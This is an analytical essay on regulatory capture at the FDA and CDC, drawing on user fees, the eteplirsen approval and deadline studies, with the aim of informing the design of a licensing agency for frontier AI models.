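# Regulatory capture in health and safety agencies: the FDA and CDC record and its lessons for an AI licensing body

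## What licensing agencies do and what it means to capture one

Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency's decisions favour the firms it oversees at the expense of the public it serves. Scholars have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, first in American railway, airline and trucking regulation and later in finance, energy and health. An accusation of capture is especially serious when the agency decides whether a firm may sell a product at all, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. In recent years lawmakers and researchers have proposed a similar licence for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A common objection is that AI companies would capture the agency that issued it. Judging that objection requires knowing what a licensing agency does and what would count as capturing it.

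### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call the FDA's method approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test a product before releasing it, then uses the test data to decide whether to allow the release. Approval regulation needs both the test requirement and the veto. A government can hold a veto without requiring any tests, as when it simply limits the number of airlines. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order on AI that the next administration revoked, required developers to report certain test results but gave no official the power to stop a release based on them.

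The two powers reinforce each other. Because a firm cannot sell without satisfying the regulator, the regulator can dictate how the firm runs its tests. The regulator's standard is also likely to be higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of such a regime to these tests rather than to the agency's decision. They also point out that a drug company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company needs a good reputation with the regulator for its future submissions. The agency and the firm each have leverage over the other.

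The FDA gained its powers over new drugs in steps. A 1938 law required manufacturers to provide evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In the early 1960s thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness, caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. The US application was still pending, and an FDA reviewer had serious reservations about the drug, according to a Congressional Research Service history. In 1962 Congress also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs work.

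Today a company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then files an Investigational New Drug application, which the FDA reviews before three phases of human trials begin. Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in people who have it. The company then submits the data from all these tests in a New Drug Application, which the FDA approves or refuses. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA observes the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though less precisely. But the company runs the trials and prepares the application on which the FDA bases its decision.

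*How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service report (Dabrowska and Thaul, 2018), describes how the FDA continues to oversee a drug after approval, for as long as it is on the market. The agency can require further studies, restrict distribution, require guides for patients or clinicians, and regulate how the company promotes the drug. It also inspects factories, collects reports of adverse events, seeks changes to labels and can take a drug off the market. Influence could therefore affect many stages of regulation besides the vote on approval, from the design of a trial to a follow-up study that the company never finishes.

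### The CDC's smaller licensing powers

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is "not primarily a regulatory agency" (Sekar, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, 2024). It mostly supports state and local health departments, gathers data and issues guidance. That guidance is not legally binding (Congressional Research Service, *The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, 2022). The law review article *Prestige and Process at CDC* (2024) concludes that the agency's best tool is therefore its credibility, because people who do not trust it will not follow its advice. Anyone who captured this part of the CDC's work would gain influence over advice that doctors and the public listen to, but no power to block a product.

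Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act gives the CDC some power to issue orders against the spread of disease between states, and the agency used it to halt evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* warned that the order raised larger questions about the extent of that authority, and the Supreme Court blocked the moratorium in August 2021.

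The CDC's licensing powers are narrower and less well known. Any laboratory that wants to possess, use or transfer a "select agent", such as the organism that causes anthrax, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture. The programme's annual report for 2024 counted 230 registered organisations, with the CDC as lead agency for 193 of them, and 196 inspections. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration but did neither that year, which could reflect careful laboratories or lenient inspectors. In 2024 the CDC also issued 2,526 permits to import infectious material, according to its *Protecting Public Health Through Regulations, Inspections, and Monitoring* (2026). Inspections continued in 2025 despite a lapse in funding at both parent departments, according to a summary published in June 2026 (Federal Select Agent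 Program, 2026).

Respirator approval is the closest parallel to drug approval. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the CDC, tests and approves respirators. Its approval works as a licence because federal workplace rules require employers to choose certified models, as the trade magazine ISHN noted in *With NIOSH gone, who tests and approves respirators* during the deep staff cuts of 2025. The government has since reversed the cuts, according to the trade association ISEA's *NIOSH Staffing Cuts Reversed*, and the programme is running. NIOSH's *About Respirator Approval Program* (2025) reports more than 9,000 active approvals and describes checks on products after approval. Between January and June 2026, NIOSH approved 142 new respirators, 87 of them self-contained breathing apparatus or combinations that include it (NIOSH, 2026).

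### The parts of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry's influence causes a policy outcome that is against the public interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a similar definition in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy*. Under this definition, firms that lobby hard for a bad rule and lose have not captured the agency. A mistake the agency makes without any firm's involvement is not capture either, though it may be just as harmful. Firms also sometimes lobby successfully for a policy that serves the public, which is influence but not capture.

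Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition. They look for regulation that departs from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and they require both intent and action by the industry. Showing that an industry profits from a rule is not enough, since the profit may come from coincidence, from a mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They accept that this standard may miss real cases, but they think mistaken claims of capture are far more common at present. The standard mainly misses influence that nobody planned, which a definition without intent can include.

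The "public interest" is hard to define. People disagree, for example, about how much risk a patient should accept to get a drug sooner, and every finding of capture depends on some answer to such questions. An approval that looks like a favour to a company may look overdue to a patient with no other treatment. Carpenter and Moss ask a critic to state and defend a standard of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They do not choose between basing that standard on the settled will of democratic majorities and basing it on cost-benefit analysis. Applying such a standard to a particular decision is a separate problem of evidence.

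Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off if the activity were unregulated, or if the policy and the agency were completely replaced. They suspect that milder capture is fairly widespread, in which industry influence harms the public somewhat but the regulation still does net good. Proof that firms have swayed an agency's decisions therefore does not by itself justify abolishing the agency.

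### Rules too strict and rules too lax

The best-known theory came from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers have linked the two.

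Stigler began from the state's power to coerce. An industry could use that power to obtain a subsidy, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, so an industry usually does better by keeping newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the airline regulator, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The federal deposit insurer had used its powers to reduce entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell steadily, even as the freight they hauled grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year. Stigler thought that a direct and informed vote would reject a scheme such as the oil import quotas of the time. But voting on single issues is too burdensome, so citizens leave such matters to representatives with wide discretion.

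In one statistical test, Stigler compared the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted the limits low. Stigler found higher limits in states where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer and trucks were therefore less of a threat, and where more of the highways had a good surface. Together these three measures explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits a theory of competing interests. It is weaker support for the idea that industry simply gets its way, because farmers opposed the railways and because protecting poor roads from heavy trucks serves the public.

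The argument also applies to medicines. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that proving a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and that large established firms can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. A big company might therefore welcome strict FDA requirements. Entry-barrier capture occurs when established firms use strict rules in this way to keep competitors out. A heavier burden on small firms is not enough to show capture, because it may be a side effect of a rule with a good purpose.

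ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, acknowledges that industries have fought new regulation too often for Stigler's theory to explain how regulation begins. Daniel Carpenter makes the same objection about drugs in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, saying that the pharmaceutical industry strongly opposed many of the powers the FDA acquired.

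Firms that lose that fight in Congress can still win it inside the agency. In weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", firms obtain laxer rules or enforcement than the public interest requires. For instance, the agency may use its tools feebly or read its jurisdiction narrowly. Carpenter and Moss judge that industry pressure to reduce the scope of regulation is probably now much more common than pressure to expand it, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental rules.

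The two theories predict opposite errors. Under entry-barrier capture, a licensing agency should refuse or delay good products, especially those of newcomers, whereas under weakening capture it should approve bad products and leave known dangers on sale. A run of quick approvals for small companies would count against Stigler's account but might be consistent with weakening capture. The remedies also conflict. Repealing a licence requirement lets in newcomers shut out by an entry barrier, but where firms have already weakened the rules, repeal removes the protection that remains. An established company may also want strict requirements for its rivals and lenient inspection for itself, so a charge of capture needs to specify which decisions were wrong and whether they were too strict or too lax.

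### Influence without payment, and what capture is not

Industry can influence a regulator without using money. In information capture, firms gain influence by controlling what evidence and arguments reach the regulator, for example by setting the agenda or overwhelming officials with material. In cultural capture, shared background, status or assumptions lead officials to see problems as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would still ask for evidence that firms set out to produce that outlook, and such evidence is hard to get.

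Bribery is a crime with a payer and a recipient, which makes it narrower than capture. In the late 1980s several FDA employees who handled generic drugs, the copies of medicines whose patents have run out, took money and gifts from manufacturers that wanted favourable treatment for their applications. Mylan, a competitor that suspected the FDA was favouring its rivals, hired private detectives and took what they found to Congress. Officials and executives were convicted, and in 1992 Congress gave the FDA new powers to bar offenders from the drug business. Bribes can be a means of capture if they turn policy against the public, but these payments bought favours for some firms at the expense of others in the same industry. Wei and colleagues left bribery out of their analysis of American AI policy because they considered it less relevant there.

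Ordinary lobbying is lawful persuasion, and the public may gain from it. ISHN's *NIOSH approval of respirators alive and well after a close call* describes how trade and professional bodies lobbied Congress to keep the respirator approval programme funded when cuts at NIOSH put it at risk. The manufacturers had a commercial motive, since they need approvals to get products to market, but workers also need tested respirators.

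Regulators also have to learn from the people who make the product. When the CDC writes a binding rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments and must respond to them in the final version. A respirator maker whose comment points out a real flaw in a proposed test has given useful technical advice, even if the correction saves the company money.

Some harmful decisions are honest errors with no industry influence behind them. One example is the CDC's first COVID-19 test kit, which failed in early 2020, when the country badly needed it. In a report that Sekar cites, the health department's inspector general traced the failure to weaknesses in the CDC's internal controls.

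Political interference means that elected or appointed leaders override an agency's judgement, with or without industry support. The NIOSH cuts came from the administration, and the industry that NIOSH regulates fought them. An agency can suffer from both kinds of pressure at once. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) makes this complaint about the FDA. Drug companies pay fees that cover part of the cost of the agency's reviews, and critics see those fees as a channel of influence. The fees do not protect the FDA from political dysfunction, however, because the agency stops collecting them whenever the government shuts down.

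## What would prove capture, and what else explains decisions that favour industry

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things: an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. Many accusations offer the industry's motive in place of evidence that it acted, since firms' efforts to sway officials are hard to document. But a regulated firm nearly always has a motive. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which a father and son argued bitterly days before the father was killed. The argument makes the son a reasonable suspect, but it would hardly justify a conviction.

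They find the same weakness in a famous letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had set up a federal commission to regulate the railways. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views and would shield them from harsher laws. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected, not how the commission later behaved.

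In 1992, the economist Kip Viscusi presumed that large firms valued federal limits on workplace cotton dust as a barrier to newcomers, because the firms had already paid to comply and no longer asked for changes. That may be right, but a rule can also survive because Congress finds it hard to change anything or because the public likes it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

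A tie to industry, such as a fee, a former job or a friendship, shows how influence could have reached an official, but proving capture also requires showing that the influence changed a decision. A bad outcome alone is even weaker evidence, because honest error or political interference can produce one. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds that decisions may match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public happen to want the same thing, or because officials have sound reasons to treat some firms differently from others.

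This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think that airline regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest in the United States, and even there they find industry action hard to prove. A charge of capture that fails this test may therefore still be true.

### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

Large drug companies tend to get faster approvals from the FDA than small ones, which looks like the favouritism that Stigler's theory predicts. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to ask whether the same pattern could arise under a regulator with no wish to help large firms. The regulator in the model wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. As trial results for a new drug come in, it repeatedly chooses whether to approve the drug or wait for more data. It cannot undo a bad approval, because a recall would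 reveal the mistake and leave its reputation damaged.

Each drug has a danger, µ, which is the number of people it can be expected to harm over a given period. The regulator does not know µ for a particular drug. It knows only that the danger of drugs in general follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s. By time t, the trials have revealed an amount of harm

X(t) = µt + σz(t),

where z(t) is random noise and σ measures how noisy the trials are. If the harm observed so far is x, the regulator's best estimate of the danger combines what it believed at the start with what it has seen:

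estimate = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²).

Its remaining uncertainty is S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²), which shrinks as the review goes on.

Delay also postpones the political benefit, A, that the regulator gets from approving the drug. This benefit grows with the number of patients and with how well they and their allies are organised. With a discount rate of δ, a regulator that knew the danger exactly would approve any drug for which µ was below δA. A regulator that is uncertain waits for an estimate somewhat below δA, in case further data show that the drug is worse than it looks. This safety margin reflects the value of waiting, and it narrows as uncertainty falls. For some drugs, the estimate never falls to the required level. If it does, the regulator approves, because more data would then be worth less than what it would lose by waiting.

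This rule does not depend on firm size, but it benefits large firms in two ways. The first is that the regulator becomes familiar with them sooner, because they submit more drugs. Suppose that some firms generally make safer drugs than others. The regulator learns something about a firm from each application, so it begins the firm's next review with less uncertainty and needs a smaller margin. Carpenter shows that a familiar firm with a somewhat poor safety record can even win approval sooner than an unknown firm whose drug has the same trial results, if the review is short enough or the record is not too bad.

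Large firms can also more easily afford to enter a new field first, and in the model early entrants win approval faster. The model assumes that patients who already have a drug that works stop pressing the regulator for another. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and a series of drugs, each of which cures half of those still ill. The first drug cures 500 patients, the second 250 and the third 125. The regulator therefore gains less from each successive approval and takes longer over it.

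To support the assumption about patients, Carpenter cites an episode from the AIDS epidemic. Protesters swamped FDA headquarters while the agency was reviewing the drug ddI, and the agency approved it quickly. When the high price of an existing drug, AZT, angered patients, they protested at the New York Stock Exchange instead, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

### Two diseases and two kinds of firm

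An invented example shows how far this can mislead an observer. In one of Carpenter's proofs, the expected wait for a drug that the regulator approves is 1/(δA − µ). Suppose every drug has a danger, µ, of 1 and time is measured in years. If δA is 3 for an urgent disease with well-organised patients, the expected wait is 1/(3 − 1), or six months. If δA is 1.5 for a mild disease, the expected wait is 1/(1.5 − 1), or two years. Large firms and small firms each submit ten drugs, but the large firms happen to work mostly on the urgent disease.

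| | Drugs for the urgent disease | Drugs for the mild disease | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 8, at 6 months each | 2, at 24 months each | 9.6 months |
| Small firms | 2, at 6 months each | 8, at 24 months each | 20.4 months |

On average, small firms wait more than twice as long as large firms, even though the regulator never considers who made a drug. The gap disappears among drugs for the same disease.

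Suppose large firms' lobbying raises δA from 1.5 to 2 for their own drugs against the mild disease. Their wait for those drugs falls to one year, while small firms still wait two. This gap remains when the analyst compares only drugs for the same disease, but it does not prove capture, because the agency's familiarity with large firms could also produce it. The analyst also has to compare firms that have submitted similar numbers of drugs in the past, a test Carpenter proposes. If a firm's size stops mattering once past applications are taken into account, the evidence favours learning over capture. Another test is whether the advantage of early entrants depends on how well patients are organised, which would support the model, or on how well producers are organised, which would support capture.

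The real data that Carpenter reviews do not show whether capture explains decisions that favour industry. Mary Olson studied drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 and found that firms with more research spending, employees and applications had shorter approval times. Olson thought the FDA treats such traits as signs of a better product, but the finding also fits Carpenter's model and the theory of capture.

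Carpenter's model shows what learning could do, but it does not show what happened at the FDA. It assumes that firms do not change what they submit in response to the regulator, and that the regulator already knows how well a drug works and has to learn only how dangerous it is. The model also does not rule out capture, because it includes a term for a firm's political clout, which increases the advantage of entering early.

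### Eteplirsen

In September 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which had no approved treatment. Boys with this genetic disease have almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin, lose the ability to walk, and die young. Sarepta Therapeutics designed the drug for mutations found in about 13 percent of patients. Under accelerated approval, the FDA may accept a laboratory measure in place of direct proof that patients do better, if the measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The measure for eteplirsen was the amount of dystrophin in muscle.

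The FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) contains an unusually full record of the dispute inside the agency. The main study had 12 patients, four of whom took a placebo for 24 weeks before switching to the drug. A 2013 article reported that the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin had risen to 23 percent of normal. The FDA then had three pathologists reread the images without knowing which samples came from treated patients, and the results were far less favourable. A test of the quantity of dystrophin showed a gain of 0.93 percent of the normal level after 180 weeks. In a second study, the gain after 48 weeks was about 0.3 percent.

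Citeline's *Exondys Approval* reports that Ellis Unger, who ran the office that reviewed the drug, concluded that patients would need dystrophin levels of 10 percent or more. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, rejected any such threshold and decided to approve the drug. An advisory committee had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval, though the consumer representative and both patient representatives voted for it. Unger appealed against Woodcock's decision (Unger 2016, *Agency Scientific Dispute*), but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to her.

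The legal test for accelerated approval can serve as the account of the public interest, because later trials can disprove a predicted benefit. The approval of Sarepta's drug looks poor by that test. Unger wrote that every office involved in the review thought Sarepta had failed to show that the drug worked at the dose studied, according to RAPS, a regulatory affairs publisher. However, Congress had encouraged flexibility over such drugs in 2012 and told the FDA to seek patients' views. Woodcock told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to the mistake of refusing one that works, which harms mainly patients.

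There is good evidence of a shift towards the company's interest. The FDA had refused an earlier Duchenne drug despite three randomised trials totalling 290 patients, as *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* recounts. European regulators turned eteplirsen down, according to *30 Years Since the Proposal of Exon Skipping Therapy*. The FDA's slides for the committee warned that accelerated approval cannot make up for weak clinical findings. Unger believed that no head of the drug centre had previously overruled both the reviewers and an advisory committee on whether a drug was effective.

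Sarepta's share price rose by more than 80 percent, and *Characteristics of Patients Receiving Novel Muscular Dystrophy Drugs* puts the price it set for the drug at about $300,000 a year for a patient of typical weight. Carpenter and Moss look for a repeated shift, and there was a second episode. FDA staff refused Sarepta's next Duchenne drug, golodirsen, whose application relied on the same laboratory measure, but a senior official granted the company's appeal, according to Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*.

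Sarepta tried to influence the outcome. Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often* describes emails in which company officials complained to Woodcock about the reviewers' requests and begged for approval several times. The company had also issued a press release in 2013 claiming a remarkable effect, which Unger thought had raised "wildly unrealistic expectations" among families. To that extent, Sarepta helped create the pressure that patients then applied.

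It is harder to show that this pressure caused the approval. Woodcock told the FDA's dispute board that she had been leaning towards approval since 2014 and had long thought the agency too conservative about accelerated approval. She and the reviewers met patient groups between six and twelve times, and members of Congress wrote to the agency. Duchenne specialists at UCLA (2016) sent a letter of concern about the delay. One reviewer told the board that the team was never sure whether it was discussing science, policy or politics.

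Woodcock had also warned that Sarepta would run short of money for research if the FDA did not approve its drug. BioPharma Dive reports that this remark troubled Califf, who questioned Woodcock and concluded that she had based the decision on the science and had not given in to pressure. Califf had just upheld the decision, so he was hardly a detached judge of it.

The record therefore supports two parts of the charge, that the FDA lowered its standard of evidence and that the company pushed for this. It does not separate the company's influence from that of patients, Congress and Woodcock's own convictions. Patient pressure fits Carpenter's model, which predicts faster approval when a disease is fatal and has no treatment and patients' families are vocal. But the model assumes that a drug's effectiveness is known, and the FDA's staff disagreed about whether this drug worked. In WNYC Studios'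 *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter says the agency openly relaxes evidence requirements for severe, untreatable diseases as a matter of policy.

Later trials have not resolved the dispute. A 96-week study of 79 boys found dystrophin at 0.63 percent of normal, according to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*. The boys declined more slowly than untreated patients in other records, but the study had no suitable control group. Viltolarsen, a similar drug, did no better than a placebo in its confirmatory trial. Sarepta was late with the confirmatory trial for eteplirsen but could keep selling the drug in the meantime. Lenient enforcement of the trial deadline might be better evidence of capture that weakens regulation than the approval is, because neither patient pressure nor the lack of other treatments explains why a company should be allowed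 to miss it.

### Thalidomide, beta-blockers and the cost of caution

The company seeking to sell thalidomide pressed the FDA for approval, but the agency refused. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had reservations about the drug and kept asking for more evidence until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. An agency under the manufacturer's control would have approved it. The episode is strong evidence that capture did not weaken regulation in that one decision, but it is little evidence about the FDA's thousands of others. The agency also learned that delay can work in its favour. Carpenter notes that observers credit the refusal with a crucial part in winning the FDA its wider discretion under the 1962 law.

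Critics of that caution point to beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the beta-blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until well into the 1970s. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing a licence for AI models, attributes thousands of deaths a year to this and related delays. Any such estimate depends on how many patients doctors would have treated and how many of them the drug would have saved. The essay's explanation for the delay is more persuasive than its death toll. Officials take the blame when an approved drug does harm, but few people blame them for patients who die waiting, so they would be too cautious even if they had no contact with companies.

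Whether excessive caution counts for or against capture depends on the kind of capture alleged. Habitual delay is evidence against weakening capture, although the same agency could be lenient about drugs already on sale. Delay fits entry-barrier capture, since the maker of an established heart drug profits while a rival is stuck in review. To make a case for capture, a critic would have to show that the established firm worked to prolong the review and succeeded. According to the essay, large companies survive long reviews better than start-ups do. Carpenter agrees, but in the model large companies have that advantage under a regulator that favours nobody.

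Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of caution. Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and that, after allowing for the useless drugs it kept off the market, its net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. The main reply was that drug research was becoming less productive anyway. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which did not yet require proof that they worked. But the fall was steeper in the United States, so the law probably explains some of it.

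Even if Peltzman's figure is right, it measures what the public lost and doesn't show who was responsible. A later study by the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the 1962 law reduced innovation more at small firms than at large ones, as we would expect if large firms had captured the agency to keep competitors out. But the industry had fought many of the FDA's new powers. Large firms may have come to value the law after adapting to it, but to show capture, we would need evidence that they then worked to keep regulation stricter than the public needed.

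## Industry fees and review deadlines at the FDA

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on their own applications. In fiscal year 2025 the agency spent $1.360 billion in company fees and $399 million in general tax revenue on drug review, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, so fees covered about 77 percent of the cost. Critics argue that a regulator so dependent on an industry's money will go easy on that industry, which would be weakening capture.

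The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) created industry user fees and tied them to deadlines for the FDA's decisions. Most of the evidence of harm concerns the deadlines rather than the fees.

### Who pays, and what the FDA promises in return

In the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications. Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describe the original bargain, in which fees would pay for more reviewers to clear the backlog and the FDA would meet specific performance goals in return.

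A company owes an application fee when it submits a new drug for approval. For fiscal year 2027 the fee is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half that if it does not, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The company also owes an annual program fee of $416,857 for each approved product on the market, up to five products per application. Both fees are slightly lower than in 2026. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it does not pay again if it resubmits an application that the FDA refused.

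The FDA gains almost no fee revenue by approving more products, even though companies owe the annual program fee only on approved ones. Each year the agency calculates how much to raise, using a formula in the law that adjusts the previous year's total for inflation, workload and staffing. It then sets fees to bring in that amount, with 80 percent coming from program fees. Suppose program fees must raise $1.2 billion and companies have 3,000 products on sale. The fee is then $400,000 per product. If the FDA approves one more product, the fee falls by about $133 and the total raised stays the same.

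Congress wanted the fees to add to public money, not replace it. The FDA may collect them only if it spends at least as much tax revenue on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025. But the work has grown much faster than inflation, and fees have paid for most of the growth. Fees covered 7 percent of the programme's costs in 1993 and 75 percent in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024).

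The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate the performance goals, which go to Congress in a commitment letter along with the proposed fees. Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged. Legislators treat the renewal as must-pass because the FDA could not do without the money, and they often attach other FDA reforms to it.

The best-known goals are the review deadlines. The 1992 agreement gave the FDA 12 months to decide on a standard drug and six months for a "priority" drug, one that promised a significant improvement or had no satisfactory alternative. The 1997 renewal cut the standard deadline to 10 months. Since 2012 the review period for most new drugs has started after a 60-day check of the application, which in effect adds two months. The FDA aims to meet the deadline for nine applications in ten.

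The FDA can meet a review deadline without approving the application, by sending a "complete response letter" that refuses it for the time being and lists its faults. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76 percent of the priority applications and 68 percent of the standard applications that companies filed in fiscal year 2024.

### How fees might buy leniency

No single company can punish the FDA for a decision it dislikes by withholding its money, because the fees are compulsory. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* stresses that they go into a common pool and are "not a fee for service". The industry as a whole has more leverage, since it could lobby Congress to let the fee law lapse, but companies would then wait longer for decisions on their own drugs.

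Comparing the FDA's drug and medical device programmes also gives weak evidence against the idea that dependence on industry fees alone makes a regulator lenient. In 2023 fees paid for 44 percent of the device programme, a far smaller share than for drugs, yet critics of the agency commonly consider device review the laxer of the two. The evidence is weak because Congress wrote different legal standards for drugs and devices.

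Industry has more direct influence through its part in the negotiations. In the current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the FDA credits discussions with both industry and "public stakeholders". Patient and consumer groups take part in consultations, and the public can comment on the draft, but only the companies bargain with the FDA over the goals. In a letter in the Congressional Record (2022), the administration told the Senate that the FDA had developed the goals "in consultation with representatives of regulated industry".

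The commitment letter cannot change the legal standard for approval. It deals mainly with timetables, meetings and staff, but some commitments concern the kinds of evidence the FDA will consider, such as new ways to measure benefit in rare diseases. An industry that helps choose which methods the agency develops might gradually influence what counts as proof. This form of information capture would be much harder to detect than a favour to one company.

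Deadline pressure could do harm even if officials weren't trying to please anyone. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that everyone can see when the FDA misses a deadline, and that repeatedly missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. A poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does, so an official who is short of time has reason to put meeting the deadline ahead of getting the decision right.

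BIO, the biotechnology trade association, maintains in its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) that the fees do not change the FDA's safety standards or force it to take shortcuts.

### Approvals just before a deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Among the near-deadline drugs, 14 percent later left the market because of a safety problem or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind a label can carry, compared with 3 percent of the others.

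FDA staff replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter released the raw data and admitted that the team had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too. The revised rates were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. Those rates represent only about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few disputed warnings can change the result substantially.

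The 2012 paper used more data. Carpenter and colleagues first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug that was still waiting. Among priority drugs with a six-month deadline, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 until 1997, then moved to month 10 along with the deadline. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals.

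They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007. For drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. (A 15 percent risk means odds of 15 to 85.) The comparison adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's past approvals. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the larger figure depends on only a few drugs.

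Drugs approved just before a deadline might cause more trouble even if no one rushed, because reviewers may approve simple applications early and spend longer on the worrying ones. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues compared these drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and the near-deadline drugs still had more safety problems. They also took records of advisory committee meetings as a sign that deadlines most harm the last stage of review, when officials settle the label and the plans for managing risk. If they are right, deadlines may lead the FDA to approve acceptable drugs with incomplete warnings more often than to approve bad drugs.

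In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the finding. They reported clear errors in the 2012 data and said the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. Once they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's critical letter in 2008, so both sides had taken part in the earlier dispute.

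Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, which followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety events, which they defined as withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety announcements, were about 1.9 times as frequent among products approved close to a deadline. But products with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, so speed itself does not seem to be the problem. A very quick review may mean that there was little to argue about.

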